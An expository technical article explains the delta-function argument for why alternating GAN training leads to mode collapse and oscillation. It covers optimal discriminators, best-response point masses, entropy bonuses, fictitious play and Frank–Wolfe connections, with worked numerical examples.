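# Why alternating training makes GANs oscillate and collapse: the delta-function argument

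## What is a GAN, and what do mode collapse and oscillation mean?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning method for making new data, most often images, that resemble a collection of real examples. It uses two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into an output such as a picture. The discriminator scores a picture, real or generated, by how likely it is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator so that its scores better separate real pictures from generated ones, and adjusts the generator so that its pictures score higher. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator and discriminator to counterfeiters and police, who compete until the fakes pass for genuine money.

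GANs are hard to train. A generator that should produce every kind of picture in the training data may produce only a few kinds, which is called mode collapse, or its output may keep shifting from one kind to another without settling, which is called oscillation. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) gives mode collapse as one reason GANs are no longer the usual first choice for generating data. According to a well-known explanation, the delta-function argument, both problems arise because the generator and discriminator are trained in turn, and while the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by producing a single output.

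### The value function and the training loop

Let x stand for one data point, say an image, and p_data for the probability distribution of real images. The noise z is a list of random numbers from a fixed, simple distribution, typically a Gaussian. G(z) is the output that the generator makes from z, and since z is random the outputs have a distribution of their own, p_G. D(x) is the discriminator's score, a number between 0 and 1 that one reads as the probability that x is real. The value function of the game is

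V(D,G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E means an average, over real images x in the first term and over noise z in the second. Training raises V by changing D and lowers it by changing G. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is zero at 1 and falls without limit towards 0, so V reaches its ceiling of 0 when the discriminator gives 1 to every real image and 0 to every generated one. A discriminator that answers 1/2 to everything gets 2 log(1/2), which is −log 4 or about −1.39. Only the second term contains G. The generator's loss therefore makes no direct reference to the real data, as Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, pointed out; all information about the data comes through the discriminator.

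The training procedure in the 2014 paper, its Algorithm 1, is a short loop:

1. The computer draws a batch of m noise vectors and a batch of m real examples, averages log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))) over them, and moves the discriminator's parameters one small step up the gradient of that average. The generator stays as it is.
2. It repeats this k times, with fresh batches each time.
3. It draws one more batch of noise and moves the generator's parameters one small step down the gradient of the average of log(1 − D(G(z))). Now the discriminator stays as it is.
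4. It goes back to the start.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not train the discriminator to completion before each generator step because the computation would be prohibitive and the discriminator would overfit on a finite dataset. They argued that k discriminator steps per generator step would keep the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly enough. In their experiments they set k = 1, which requires the least computation but makes their argument depend heavily on that condition.

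GAN training can also update both networks simultaneously, one step each, instead of alternating. By late 2016, Goodfellow preferred this scheme and thought it worked best in practice. The difference matters less for the delta-function argument than it may seem, because the generator's gradient treats the discriminator as a constant in both schemes.

### The optimal discriminator

Suppose that the generator is fixed and that one may choose D freely, setting its value at each x without regard to its value anywhere else. The two averages in V then combine into a single integral over x of

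p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Since the values of D are independent of one another, it is enough to maximise this expression at each x separately. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_G(x) and y for D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b), and the function curves downwards, so this is its maximum. Hence the optimal discriminator is

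D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)).

An output three times as common in the data as among the generator's outputs gets a score of 3/4. An output equally common in both gets 1/2, however realistic it looks. Goodfellow noted that the derivation assumes both densities are nonzero everywhere, because otherwise training never visits some points and their scores are undefined. The derivation also assumes each score can be set separately, but changing a real network's parameters changes its scores at many points together.

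What is the generator's loss against D*? Putting the formula back into V gives

E[log p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + p_G(x))] + E[log p_G(x)/(p_data(x) + p_G(x))],

with the first average over the data and the second over the generator's outputs. Two standard measures of difference between distributions turn this into something readable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over x from p, of log(p(x)/q(x)). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, compares p and q each with their even mixture M = (p + q)/2 and takes the mean of the two results: JSD(p‖q) = ½KL(p‖M) + ½KL(q‖M). Replacing each denominator above by half of itself, so that M appears, takes out one log 2 per term, and the loss becomes

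−log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data‖p_G).

*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) gives the proof that these divergences are never negative and are zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the loss reaches its minimum of −log 4 exactly when p_G equals p_data, in which case D* is 1/2 everywhere.

Suppose the data consist of two outputs, A and B, each appearing half of the time, and the generator produces only A. The optimal discriminator scores A at 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and B at 1. The value is then ½ log(1/3) + ½ log 1 + log(2/3), about −0.95, compared with −1.39 for a generator that produces both outputs equally often. Dropping B therefore increases the generator's loss, provided that the discriminator has already adjusted to the change.

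In practice, the generator usually trains on a different loss. Early in training, the discriminator classifies the generator's poor outputs as fake with high confidence, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat and provides hardly any gradient. With the non-saturating loss, the generator instead maximises log D(G(z)), which has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient at that stage. However, the two networks then no longer share one value function.

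### Why the order of moves matters

The game of matching pennies illustrates two more terms, best response and equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails on a coin. If the coins match, the first player (the matcher) wins a penny from the second; if they differ, the second wins a penny from the first. A best response is the choice that does best against the other player's current choice. The matcher's best response to heads is heads, and the other player's is tails. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium in this game, because one player always gains by switching. Once that player switches, the other gains by switching too, so the players cycle through the four combinations forever.

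A player who always shows heads is playing a point mass, or delta function, which is a distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome. If the players may randomise, the game does have an equilibrium, in which each shows heads half the time and neither can gain by doing anything else.

When the players move in turn and the second sees the first's choice, the result depends on who goes first. The matcher tries to maximise the payoff. If the opponent goes first, the matcher wins the penny and the payoff is +1. This order is called minimax, because the minimum is taken outside the maximum. If the matcher goes first, the order is maximin, and the matcher loses the penny for a payoff of −1. If the players can commit to odds of heads or tails instead of a definite face, both orders give 0.

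Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argued that a standard GAN is a sequential game of this kind, in which the first player picks a generator and the second picks a discriminator in response. This order is called minimax, and the Jensen–Shannon result assumes it. In the reverse order, maximin, the generator responds to a given discriminator. The two orders give the same result when the payoff is convex in the minimising player's variables and concave in the other's. In general they differ, and the payoff lacks this structure when the variables are neural network parameters. Training with small gradient steps on both networks does not clearly favour either order. Goodfellow wrote that people use such steps hoping for minimax behaviour but often get something like maximin.

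The ideal solution, p_G = p_data and D = 1/2 everywhere, is an equilibrium, but the generator's loss alone does not keep the generator there. Barnett showed that a generator with a single output gets the same value, −log 4, against that constant discriminator, and the formula for V shows that every other generator does too. Moving away from p_data raises the generator's loss only after the discriminator reacts.

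### Four failures that often share a name

A mode is a high-probability region of the data distribution. In a collection of handwritten digits, each of the ten digits is roughly one mode. The constructed examples below use such a collection.

In complete collapse, the generator produces the same output for every noise input, such as an identical 7 each time. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes this as the worst case of mode collapse. Goodfellow reported in 2016 that complete collapse was rare in practice but partial collapse was common. In partial collapse, the generator might produce many images with the same colours and textures, or several views of the same dog.

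Partial collapse can mean missing modes or low variety within a mode. A generator with missing modes might draw good, varied 1s and 7s but never a 4. A generator with low variety within a mode draws all ten digits, but every 4 has nearly the same slant and thickness. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) tested for the two faults separately, using digits in random colours to test for low variety. They found that the lack of variety in colour was almost invisible to the eye, so looking at samples is a poor way to check for this fault.

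Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, trained small GANs on points along a ring and measured recall and coverage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Recall reflects whether generated points can reach the real ones, while coverage is more sensitive to how evenly they do so. A plain GAN had a recall of 0.754 and a coverage of 0.336. Adding a gradient penalty, a loss that penalizes steep slopes in the discriminator's score, raised recall to 0.948 but coverage only to 0.372. The generator reached nearly all of the ring but still crowded its points into parts of it. Low recall doesn't always mean that the generator is missing clusters, though. On a second dataset of separate Gaussian clusters, the same penalty stopped the generator from missing any, yet recall was only 0.267, presumably because recall also falls when the points are packed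 tightly inside each cluster.

Oscillation is a fault in the course of training, whereas the other three can all be present in a single snapshot. The networks keep moving between states without settling. Goodfellow described GANs that pass from generating one kind of sample to generating another and never reach an equilibrium. In the digit example, the generator might draw only 7s for a while, then only 3s, then 7s again, so it oscillates and each snapshot also shows collapse. It could also oscillate without losing a mode, if it drew all ten digits throughout while their average thickness swung back and forth. A generator that gets stuck drawing only 7s has collapsed without oscillating. Metz and colleagues listed collapse and oscillation as separate problems, though they compared the two networks to players of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where turn-taking can produce endless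 cycles. Loss curves that swing up and down are common in GAN training, but they aren't enough to tell which of these faults is present.

### The puzzle

In the ideal game, the generator's best distribution is the data distribution, and Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches it under conditions that include a fully optimised discriminator at every step. With actual networks, an equilibrium may not exist. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) showed that some GAN games lack even a local equilibrium, which is a pair of settings from which neither network can gain by making a small change alone. Still, the minimax problem is the right one to solve, and a generator that drops half of the data scores badly on it. Twelve years after the first GANs, *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes mode collapse as the central concern with adversarial training.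 Why does a procedure built to solve the minimax problem so often produce a generator that scores badly on it, or fail to settle at all?

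## Why is the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator a single point?

In a constructed example, a generator can make only three outputs, which the discriminator scores at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. While these scores stay fixed, the generator's loss for an output with score D is log(1 − D), so the three losses are −0.357, −0.916 and −0.693. A generator that makes all three outputs equally often has a loss of −0.655, the average of these numbers, while one that makes only the second has a loss of −0.916. Lower is better, and no mixture goes below −0.916, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it.

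The frequency of each output in the real data plays no part in this calculation, beyond its earlier influence on the scores.

### The general result

With D fixed, only the second term of V matters to the generator. It is the sum over all outputs (an integral, if they are continuous) of

p_G(x) · log(1 − D(x)).

Each output contributes its probability times a fixed number, so the loss is linear in p_G. For example, if one generator has a loss of −0.4 and another −0.8, choosing between them with a fair coin for each output gives a loss of −0.6. The loss therefore doesn't reward mixing or penalize repetition. The possible distributions over three outputs form a triangle with the three point masses at its corners. A linear function on a triangle always reaches its minimum at a corner, though it may also reach it elsewhere.

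Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, pointed out that V is linear in p_G when D is fixed but strongly concave in D when the generator is fixed. A strongly concave function curves downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, so it has a single peak. This is why the optimal discriminator can give an intermediate score such as 1/3 or 3/4, while the generator's best response concentrates on a single point.

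Barnett proved the result for an idealised game in which G can be any function from noise to outputs. His Proposition 2.6.1 assumes that D is continuous and that the data space is compact, which for lists of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. An optimal generator then sends every noise vector z to an output where D is at its maximum. The proof has three steps:

1. A continuous function on a compact space has a maximum, so there is at least one top-scoring output.
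2. Only the second term of V depends on G.
3. Since log(1 − D) falls as D rises, the generator minimises its loss by making D(G(z)) as large as possible for each z.

The third step is that the loss from one noise vector z does not depend on where the generator sends the others. Goodfellow compared this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Each z is like an episode with its own reward. If one output scores higher than all others, the generator's best response is to map every z to it, which makes p_G a point mass.

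A typical neural network can output the same point for every z. Setting the weights of its last layer to zero leaves only that layer's bias terms, so the output no longer depends on z. If a generator's design rules out constant outputs, its best response would be as concentrated as the design allows.

### Ties, jumps and unbounded spaces

The proposition allows for ties. If the scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the generator can split its probability between the first two outputs in any proportion, and its loss stays at −0.916. A tie therefore permits some diversity but doesn't require it. Changing the scores by a thousandth can break the tie and determine where all of the generator's probability goes. At 0.601, 0.6 and 0.3, the only best response is a point mass on the first output, and at 0.6, 0.601 and 0.3, it is a point mass on the second.

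If the discriminator's score is not continuous, it may have no maximum. Let the outputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the score be x/2 for every x below 1 but 0 at x = 1. The score approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, so for every generator there is a better one whose outputs lie just below 1, and no best response exists. This makes little practical difference, because any generator with a nearly optimal loss still puts nearly all of its outputs just below 1.

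Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so trained discriminators usually meet the condition. The theoretical optimum D* may not meet it, because D* can jump where one of the two distributions stops abruptly. *On the Lipschitz Regularity of Optimal Discriminators* finds that, under non-parametric assumptions, the Lipschitz constant of D* (its steepest slope) grows without bound in some regions.

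Compactness rules out another case in which no output scores highest. Suppose an output can be any real number and the score rises steadily from left to right, approaching 1 but never reaching it. The generator can then always reduce its loss by moving everything further to the right. Barnett argued that assuming compactness is reasonable in practice because a greyscale image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, so the space of images is compact. These bounds stop the generator's outputs from growing without limit, but the best response may lie on the edge of the space, for example at an image with many pixels fully black or fully white. The proposition does not imply that the top-scoring output looks real. It might be an odd image that the discriminator has never had to reject.

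There is one more exception, because Barnett allows D to give an output a score of exactly 1. The logarithm of 1 − D is then minus infinity, so any generator that makes such an output with positive probability has a loss of minus infinity, no matter what else it makes. Many spread-out generators therefore tie with the point mass. In practice, the discriminator usually ends in a sigmoid function, which keeps the score strictly below 1.

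### Other losses give the same answer

The proof used only two facts about the loss: that it is an average over the generator's outputs, and that the loss for each output falls as its score rises. The non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), has both properties. Goodfellow compared it with the original loss and with a third one, which makes the generator minimise KL(p_data‖p_G) if the discriminator is optimal, as in maximum-likelihood training. He noted that in all of these games the generator's cost falls as D(G(z)) rises, and that they differ in where it falls fastest. Leaving out constant factors, the losses in the constructed example are:

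| Generator's loss for one output | D = 0.3 | D = 0.6 | D = 0.5 | All three equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: log(1 − D) | −0.357 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.655 |
| Non-saturating: −log D | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 0.803 |
| Maximum likelihood: −D/(1 − D) | −0.429 | −1.500 | −1.000 | −0.976 |

The second output has the lowest loss in every row, most surprisingly in the maximum-likelihood row. The maximum-likelihood loss is based on KL(p_data‖p_G), which is infinite for a generator that never makes something found in the data. But that penalty appears only when the discriminator has adjusted to the generator, and here the discriminator is fixed.

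A Wasserstein GAN (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, *Wasserstein GAN*, 2017) replaces the discriminator with a critic f whose score can be any real number. Training the critic increases the gap between its average scores on real and generated data, while a limit on its Lipschitz constant keeps it from becoming too steep. For the best possible critic, this gap equals, up to a scale factor, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

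The generator's loss, −E[f(G(z))], is again an average over outputs, so the best response is a point mass wherever f is highest. The limit on slope makes f continuous but not flat. In a demonstration with two Gaussian distributions, Arjovsky and colleagues found that the critic converged to a linear function. A linear function has no highest point on an unbounded line, so a generator minimizing its loss would push its outputs away forever. In a bounded space, they would all end up at an edge.

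### An entropy bonus makes the best response spread out

To get a different answer, we have to add a term to the loss that isn't an average of fixed scores. The simplest candidate is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 for a point mass, and for three outputs it reaches its maximum of log 3, about 1.10, when they are equally likely.

Suppose that the generator minimises its usual loss minus τ·H, where τ is the weight of the bonus. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a common constant, as the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 demands, gives

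p(x) proportional to exp(−loss(x)/τ).

For the original loss and a bonus weight of 1, p(x) is proportional to 1/(1 − D(x)). In the constructed example, this is 1.43, 2.5 and 2 for the three outputs, and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.241, 0.422 and 0.337. The loss including the bonus is −1.780, compared with −1.754 for the uniform generator and −0.916 for the point mass, which gets no bonus. The second output is still the most common, but dropping the others no longer minimizes the loss. The effect on the loss of making an output slightly more often now depends on how common that output already is. When it is very rare, the increase adds enough entropy to outweigh its lower score.

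*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a more general result for a generator penalized in proportion to the KL divergence between its distribution and a fixed reference distribution. This penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term linear in the generator's probabilities. The best response is then unique, and it gives every option a nonzero probability as long as the reference does. The paper concludes that the generator cannot collapse, but a nonzero probability can be very small. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the probabilities in the example become 0.003, 0.900 and 0.097, and the distribution approaches a point mass as the weight shrinks further.

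The drawback of a large bonus is that it moves the equilibrium away from the data. Suppose, in another constructed example, that the three outputs make up 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the data. With the original loss and a bonus of weight 1, the generator and the discriminator are best responses to each other only when the generator's probabilities are about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The generator then produces the rarest output about two and a half times as often as it occurs in the data.

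The entropy is also hard to compute in practice, because it requires p_G(x), the probability of each output, and a GAN generator supplies only samples. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the lack of an explicit p_G(x) among the main disadvantages of their method. Language models do compute the probability of their outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that training a language model purely to maximise a reward also has a point mass as its optimum, and that a KL penalty spreads this optimum out. Some recent large-scale training nevertheless succeeds without the penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

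### The maximin reading

Goodfellow connected the point mass to the order of play. In the maximin problem, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, so it does best by sending every z to the output that the discriminator scores as most likely to be real. Goodfellow suggested that mode collapse may arise because the maximin solution differs from the minimax one.

How do they differ? Once the generator has played its best response, Barnett's result gives the value of the game for any discriminator as

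E[log D(x)] + log(1 − max D),

where the average is over real data and max D is the highest score anywhere. If the three outputs from the first example are equally common in the data, the discriminator with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 gets −0.803 − 0.916 = −1.719. A discriminator that answers 1/2 to everything gets −1.386, which is better for it. The peak at 0.6 is a liability, since the generator will put all of its probability there. With a peak at any given height, raising the other scores to the same height costs nothing in the second term and improves the first. So the best discriminator is flat across the data, with a common score y that maximises log y + log(1 − y), and that score is 1/2.

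The maximin value of the ideal game is therefore −log 4, the same as the minimax value. Flokas and colleagues explained this kind of agreement with von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies when the players choose scores and probabilities directly instead of network parameters. The minimax problem has a unique solution, p_G = p_data, but in the maximin problem, once the discriminator has chosen 1/2 everywhere, any generator is optimal, including the single-output one in Barnett's Corollary 2.6.2.

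The generator is likewise indifferent between outputs at the equilibrium where D is 1/2 everywhere, and the flat score gives it no gradient. The score can also be lower away from the data at equilibrium. A best response must then avoid those regions, but it still need not cover all of the data.

Only the discriminator's reaction, then, keeps the generator diverse, since nothing in the generator's own payoff does. A point mass is a best response to a flat discriminator, but the two are not an equilibrium because the discriminator would do better by changing. Likewise, in matching pennies, the only reason to randomise is that an opponent could exploit a predictable player.

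### How the argument developed

Goodfellow and colleagues warned in the 2014 paper that if the generator trains too much without an update to the discriminator, it may map too many values of z to the same output and lose the diversity it needs to model the data. They called this "the Helvetica scenario" but did not derive it. In their account, the danger depends on how far the generator moves between discriminator updates. This fits the result above, because the longer the discriminator's scores stay fixed, the closer the generator can get to its best response.

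*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains the collapse through the discriminator's gradients. The discriminator processes each example independently, so its gradients for different outputs are not coordinated and nothing makes the outputs less alike. This lack of coordination reflects the linearity of the loss. The outputs all move towards one point that the discriminator currently rates as highly realistic. The discriminator then learns that this point is fake, but gradient descent cannot separate outputs that are already identical, so the discriminator's gradients push the single point around the space forever. The paper's remedy is minibatch discrimination, which lets the discriminator compare several examples at once.

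Metz and colleagues were the first of these groups to frame the argument using a delta function. They stated that the optimal generator for any fixed discriminator is a delta function at the output the discriminator scores highest, and inferred that in standard training "each generator update step is a partial collapse towards a delta function". Barnett's proof supports the statement but not the inference, because it identifies the lowest loss over all possible generators, and a small gradient step need not move the generator towards that optimum.

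Barnett listed these papers, except the one by Salimans and colleagues, along with Goodfellow's tutorial and *Wasserstein GAN*, as claiming the result without proving it. *Wasserstein GAN* mentioned it in passing at the end of its theoretical section, describing the optimal generator for a fixed discriminator as "a sum of deltas on the points the discriminator assigns the highest values". The plural is right if it refers to points that tie for the highest value. The paper credited the observation to the 2014 paper and concluded from it that training the critic to optimality makes mode collapse impossible.

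The generator's best response can still be a single point when the critic is optimal for the Wasserstein distance. In a constructed example, the data consist of two equally common outputs, A at position 0 and B at position 1 on a line, and the generator makes only A. Half of the probability has to travel a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1/2, and f(x) = x is an optimal critic. It scores B above A because the generator makes too much of A, even though both are equally common in the data. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, the generator's best response to this critic is to make only B, which leaves the Wasserstein distance at 1/2.

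Barnett reconstructed the argument that a nearly optimal discriminator gives its highest scores to exactly the real data points, so the generator's best response covers all of them. In the original GAN, the optimal discriminator scores all real data equally, at 1, as long as none of the generator's outputs overlap with the data. But once the generator covers some modes and not others, the missing modes score higher. Even if all modes scored the same, covering every mode would be only one of the generator's best responses. Arjovsky and colleagues had a better argument for training the critic to optimality, which does not involve best responses. They proved that the generator's gradient against an optimal critic is the gradient of the Wasserstein distance, wherever both are well defined.

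## What happens when the two networks take turns playing best responses?

In a constructed example, the data consist of three outputs, A, B and C, each appearing a third of the time, and the generator starts by making only A. The discriminator moves first, and its best response scores A at (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4, and B and C at 1 because the generator never makes them. The value of the game is then ⅓ log(1/4) + log(3/4) = −0.750.

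With the original loss, an output that scores 1 has a loss of log 0, or minus infinity, so it is easier to use the non-saturating loss, which rewards the generator with log D. The reward is −1.386 for A and 0 for B and C. If the generator always makes a single output and breaks ties in alphabetical order, it responds by moving all of its probability from A to B. The discriminator then lowers B's score to 1/4 and raises A's to 1, so the generator returns to A. The two networks repeat these moves forever, and the generator never makes C.

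A different tie-breaking rule could make the generator cycle through A, B and C or jump between them at random. But as long as it produces only one output at a time, the value after every discriminator turn is −0.750, compared with −1.386 at the solution, so training is no closer to the solution after 1,000 rounds than after one. In each round the generator has collapsed completely to one output, and the oscillation is the change in that output from round to round.

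Starting near the solution doesn't help. If the generator makes A 34% of the time and B and C 33% each, the optimal discriminator scores A at 0.495 and the others at 0.503, so the generator's best response is never to make A.

In *Fictitious GAN*, Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018) found the same cycle with only two outcomes, 0 and 1. Unless the generator starts with exactly the right probabilities, it alternates between always making 0 and always making 1. They observed similar behaviour with a Wasserstein GAN.

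Metz and colleagues had described the cycle in words. The generator moves as much probability as its design and step size allow to the point the discriminator scores highest, and the discriminator then lowers the score there and evens out the scores everywhere else. They wrote that the cycle "will repeat forever or converge depending on the rate of change" of the two networks. The constructed example is the extreme case, in which both networks change as much as they can on every turn.

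The comparison with matching pennies fits this case well. The discriminator wins by matching the generator's choice of output, and the generator wins by avoiding a match. But unlike a coin, which shows only one face at a time, a single generator can make all three outputs equally often, because it receives fresh noise for each one. The solution therefore needs only one generator and one discriminator, but taking turns still fails to find it.

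In a simplified model, the cycle can survive when the networks take small steps instead of jumping to their best responses, but this depends on whether the generator's outputs move together. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the generator with 2,000 points in a plane and trained them against a real discriminator network. The data were eight small clusters arranged in a circle. When each point followed only the discriminator's gradient at its own position, the cloud of points split up and covered all eight clusters. When the gradient at each of the other points also moved it, with a fifth of the weight, the cloud stayed together and travelled from cluster to cluster indefinitely. An actual generator produces all its outputs with the same network weights, so their movements are coupled to some degree.

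### Giving the discriminator a memory

Suppose that the discriminator responds to the average of all past generators instead of only the latest one. The generator still plays its best response to the latest discriminator. The three-output example then goes as follows, with probabilities and scores in the order A, B, C:

| Round | Generator makes | Average of generators so far | Discriminator's scores | Value against the average |
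|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25, 1, 1 | −0.750 |
| 2 | B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 1 | −1.122 |
| 3 | C | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1.386 |
| 4 | A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.571, 0.571 | −1.358 |
| 5 | B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.455, 0.455, 0.625 | −1.363 |
| 6 | C | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1.386 |

In round 2 the discriminator still gives A a low score, so the generator moves to C instead of returning to A. After three rounds the average equals the data. The average then moves away from the data and matches it again every three rounds, deviating less as the history gets longer.

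The scheme also reproduces unequal frequencies. If A, B and C make up 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the data, the generator's first ten choices are A, B, C, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, which is six As, three Bs and one C. The discriminator's score for an output depends on the ratio of its frequency in the data to its frequency in the history, so the generator always picks the output most underrepresented in the history.

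Averaging the generators afterwards, without giving the discriminator a memory, would not have the same effect. In the first example, the average of the A–B cycle contains no C. In the two-outcome cycle that Ge and colleagues simulated, the data equal 1 a quarter of the time, but the generator outputs 1 every other round, so its long-run average is one half.

Even with memory, each generator has collapsed completely. Only the full history of generators matches the data, and sampling from it requires keeping every past generator and picking one at random for each output.

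### Fictitious play

Game theorists have studied this kind of memory since George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950. On every round of fictitious play, both players choose a best response to the mixture of moves the other has made so far. In a finite zero-sum game, there are finitely many moves and one player's gain is the other's loss. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any such game, the players' average strategies under fictitious play converge to equilibrium.

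Her theorem does not guarantee the same for the current moves. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact pattern for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in ever longer runs. After 900 rounds each player has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, close to the ideal third each, but the last 59 moves were all scissors. An opponent who knew about that run could win every round of it by playing rock. Against a player who chose moves at random in the overall proportions, an opponent could gain at most about 0.02 points per round on average.

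How fast the averages converge has been an open problem for most of the method's history. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes at most four times as many rounds. Wang disproved this with a game of ten moves per player in which the error shrinks only as one over the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many. One faster variant, from *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026), sets the weight of each new best response to reduce the error as much as possible, subject to a small minimum weight. The paper proves that the error then falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds, with a constant that depends on the game. The speed matters for GANs because each exact best response would require training a network to completion.

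Network parameters vary continuously, so Robinson's theorem for finite games does not apply directly. John Danskin extended it in 1954 to games with continuous payoffs and compact sets of strategies. Ge and colleagues used his result to prove that if both networks play exact best responses to each other's full history, the average of the generators' distributions converges to p_data and the discriminator's scores converge to 1/2.

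Since V is linear in p_G, responding to a mixture of past generators is the same as responding to one generator with their average distribution. As that average approaches the data distribution, each new discriminator approaches the equilibrium discriminator without any averaging. Individual generators may keep jumping, so the proof establishes convergence only for their mixture.

### Where the convergence guarantee runs out

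When only the discriminator has a memory, as in the table, training also has the same form as the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard optimisation algorithm. Frank–Wolfe minimises a convex function over a region such as the triangle of distributions over three outputs. Each step replaces the function with its tangent plane at the current point, finds the corner of the region where that plane is lowest, and moves part of the way there.

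Here the function is −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data‖p), the generator's loss once the discriminator has responded to p. Its slope in p(x) is log(1 − D*(x)), so the lowest corner is the point mass on the output with the highest score, which is the generator's best response. Adding it to a history of t generators moves the average 1/(t + 1) of the way to that corner. Alternating best responses without memory moves all the way every time, which is why it never settles. *Frank-Wolfe Algorithms for Saddle Point Problems* (2016) describes a related equivalence, first noted by Hammond in 1984. When the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, a two-player version of the method with this step size is fictitious play.

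The usual convergence guarantee for the Frank–Wolfe method requires a limit on the function's curvature, so that the tangent plane stays a reasonable approximation over the whole step. The GAN loss has no such limit. Its second derivative in p(x) is

p_data(x) / [p(x)(p_data(x) + p(x))],

which goes to infinity as p(x) goes to 0 for any output found in the data. At p(x) = 0 the score is 1 and the slope is minus infinity, the same log 0 that the three-output example had to avoid.

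This is harmless with three outputs, since the infinite slope only sends the generator to an output it hasn't made yet, but it is an obstacle with continuous data. A history of n point masses covers n points, and a real example almost never falls exactly on one, so an unrestricted discriminator can give 1 to all the data and 0 to those n points. The generator's loss then stays at its worst value of 0 no matter how long the history gets. Danskin's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the payoff is not continuous when scores can reach 0 or 1.

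Memory can still help with continuous data if each past generator makes more than one output, or if lowering the score of one image also lowers the scores of similar images, as it usually does in a neural network. How much it helps in practice is an experimental question.

### Training against past networks

Ge and colleagues turned fictitious play into a training method called Fictitious GAN, which stores past generators and discriminators in two queues. The method trains the discriminator for several gradient steps against an equal mixture of the stored generators, trains the generator for several steps against an equal mixture of the stored discriminators, and adds each updated network to its queue. When a queue is full, the method discards the oldest network in it.

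Fictitious GAN covered all eight clusters in a ring of Gaussians. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it had an Inception score of 6.63, against 6.16 for DCGAN, a standard image GAN. (The Inception score uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the generated objects are; higher is better.) For a version that also used class labels, the score rose from 7.16 to 7.27. These comparisons are weak evidence because the baseline scores came from other papers. Ge and colleagues also report that a DCGAN they reproduced scored 6.72, which is better than the fictitious version if they trained it in the ordinary way.

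The image experiments stored only five past models because memory was limited. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the convergence proof requires the full history. If there were 1,000 modes and each generator made only one output, five stored generators would leave at least 995 modes unrecorded.

Oliehoek and colleagues weighted the past networks unequally. Each round of their method has three steps:

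1. Train a new generator against the current mixture of discriminators, and a new discriminator against the current mixture of generators.
2. Measure how each new network performs against every stored opponent, and add the results to a table of payoffs.
3. Solve the small game defined by this table exactly, with linear programming, and use the equilibrium probabilities as the new mixtures.

Training stops when neither new network does better than the existing mixture. The mixtures are then an equilibrium only relative to the training method, since a stronger method might still find an improvement.

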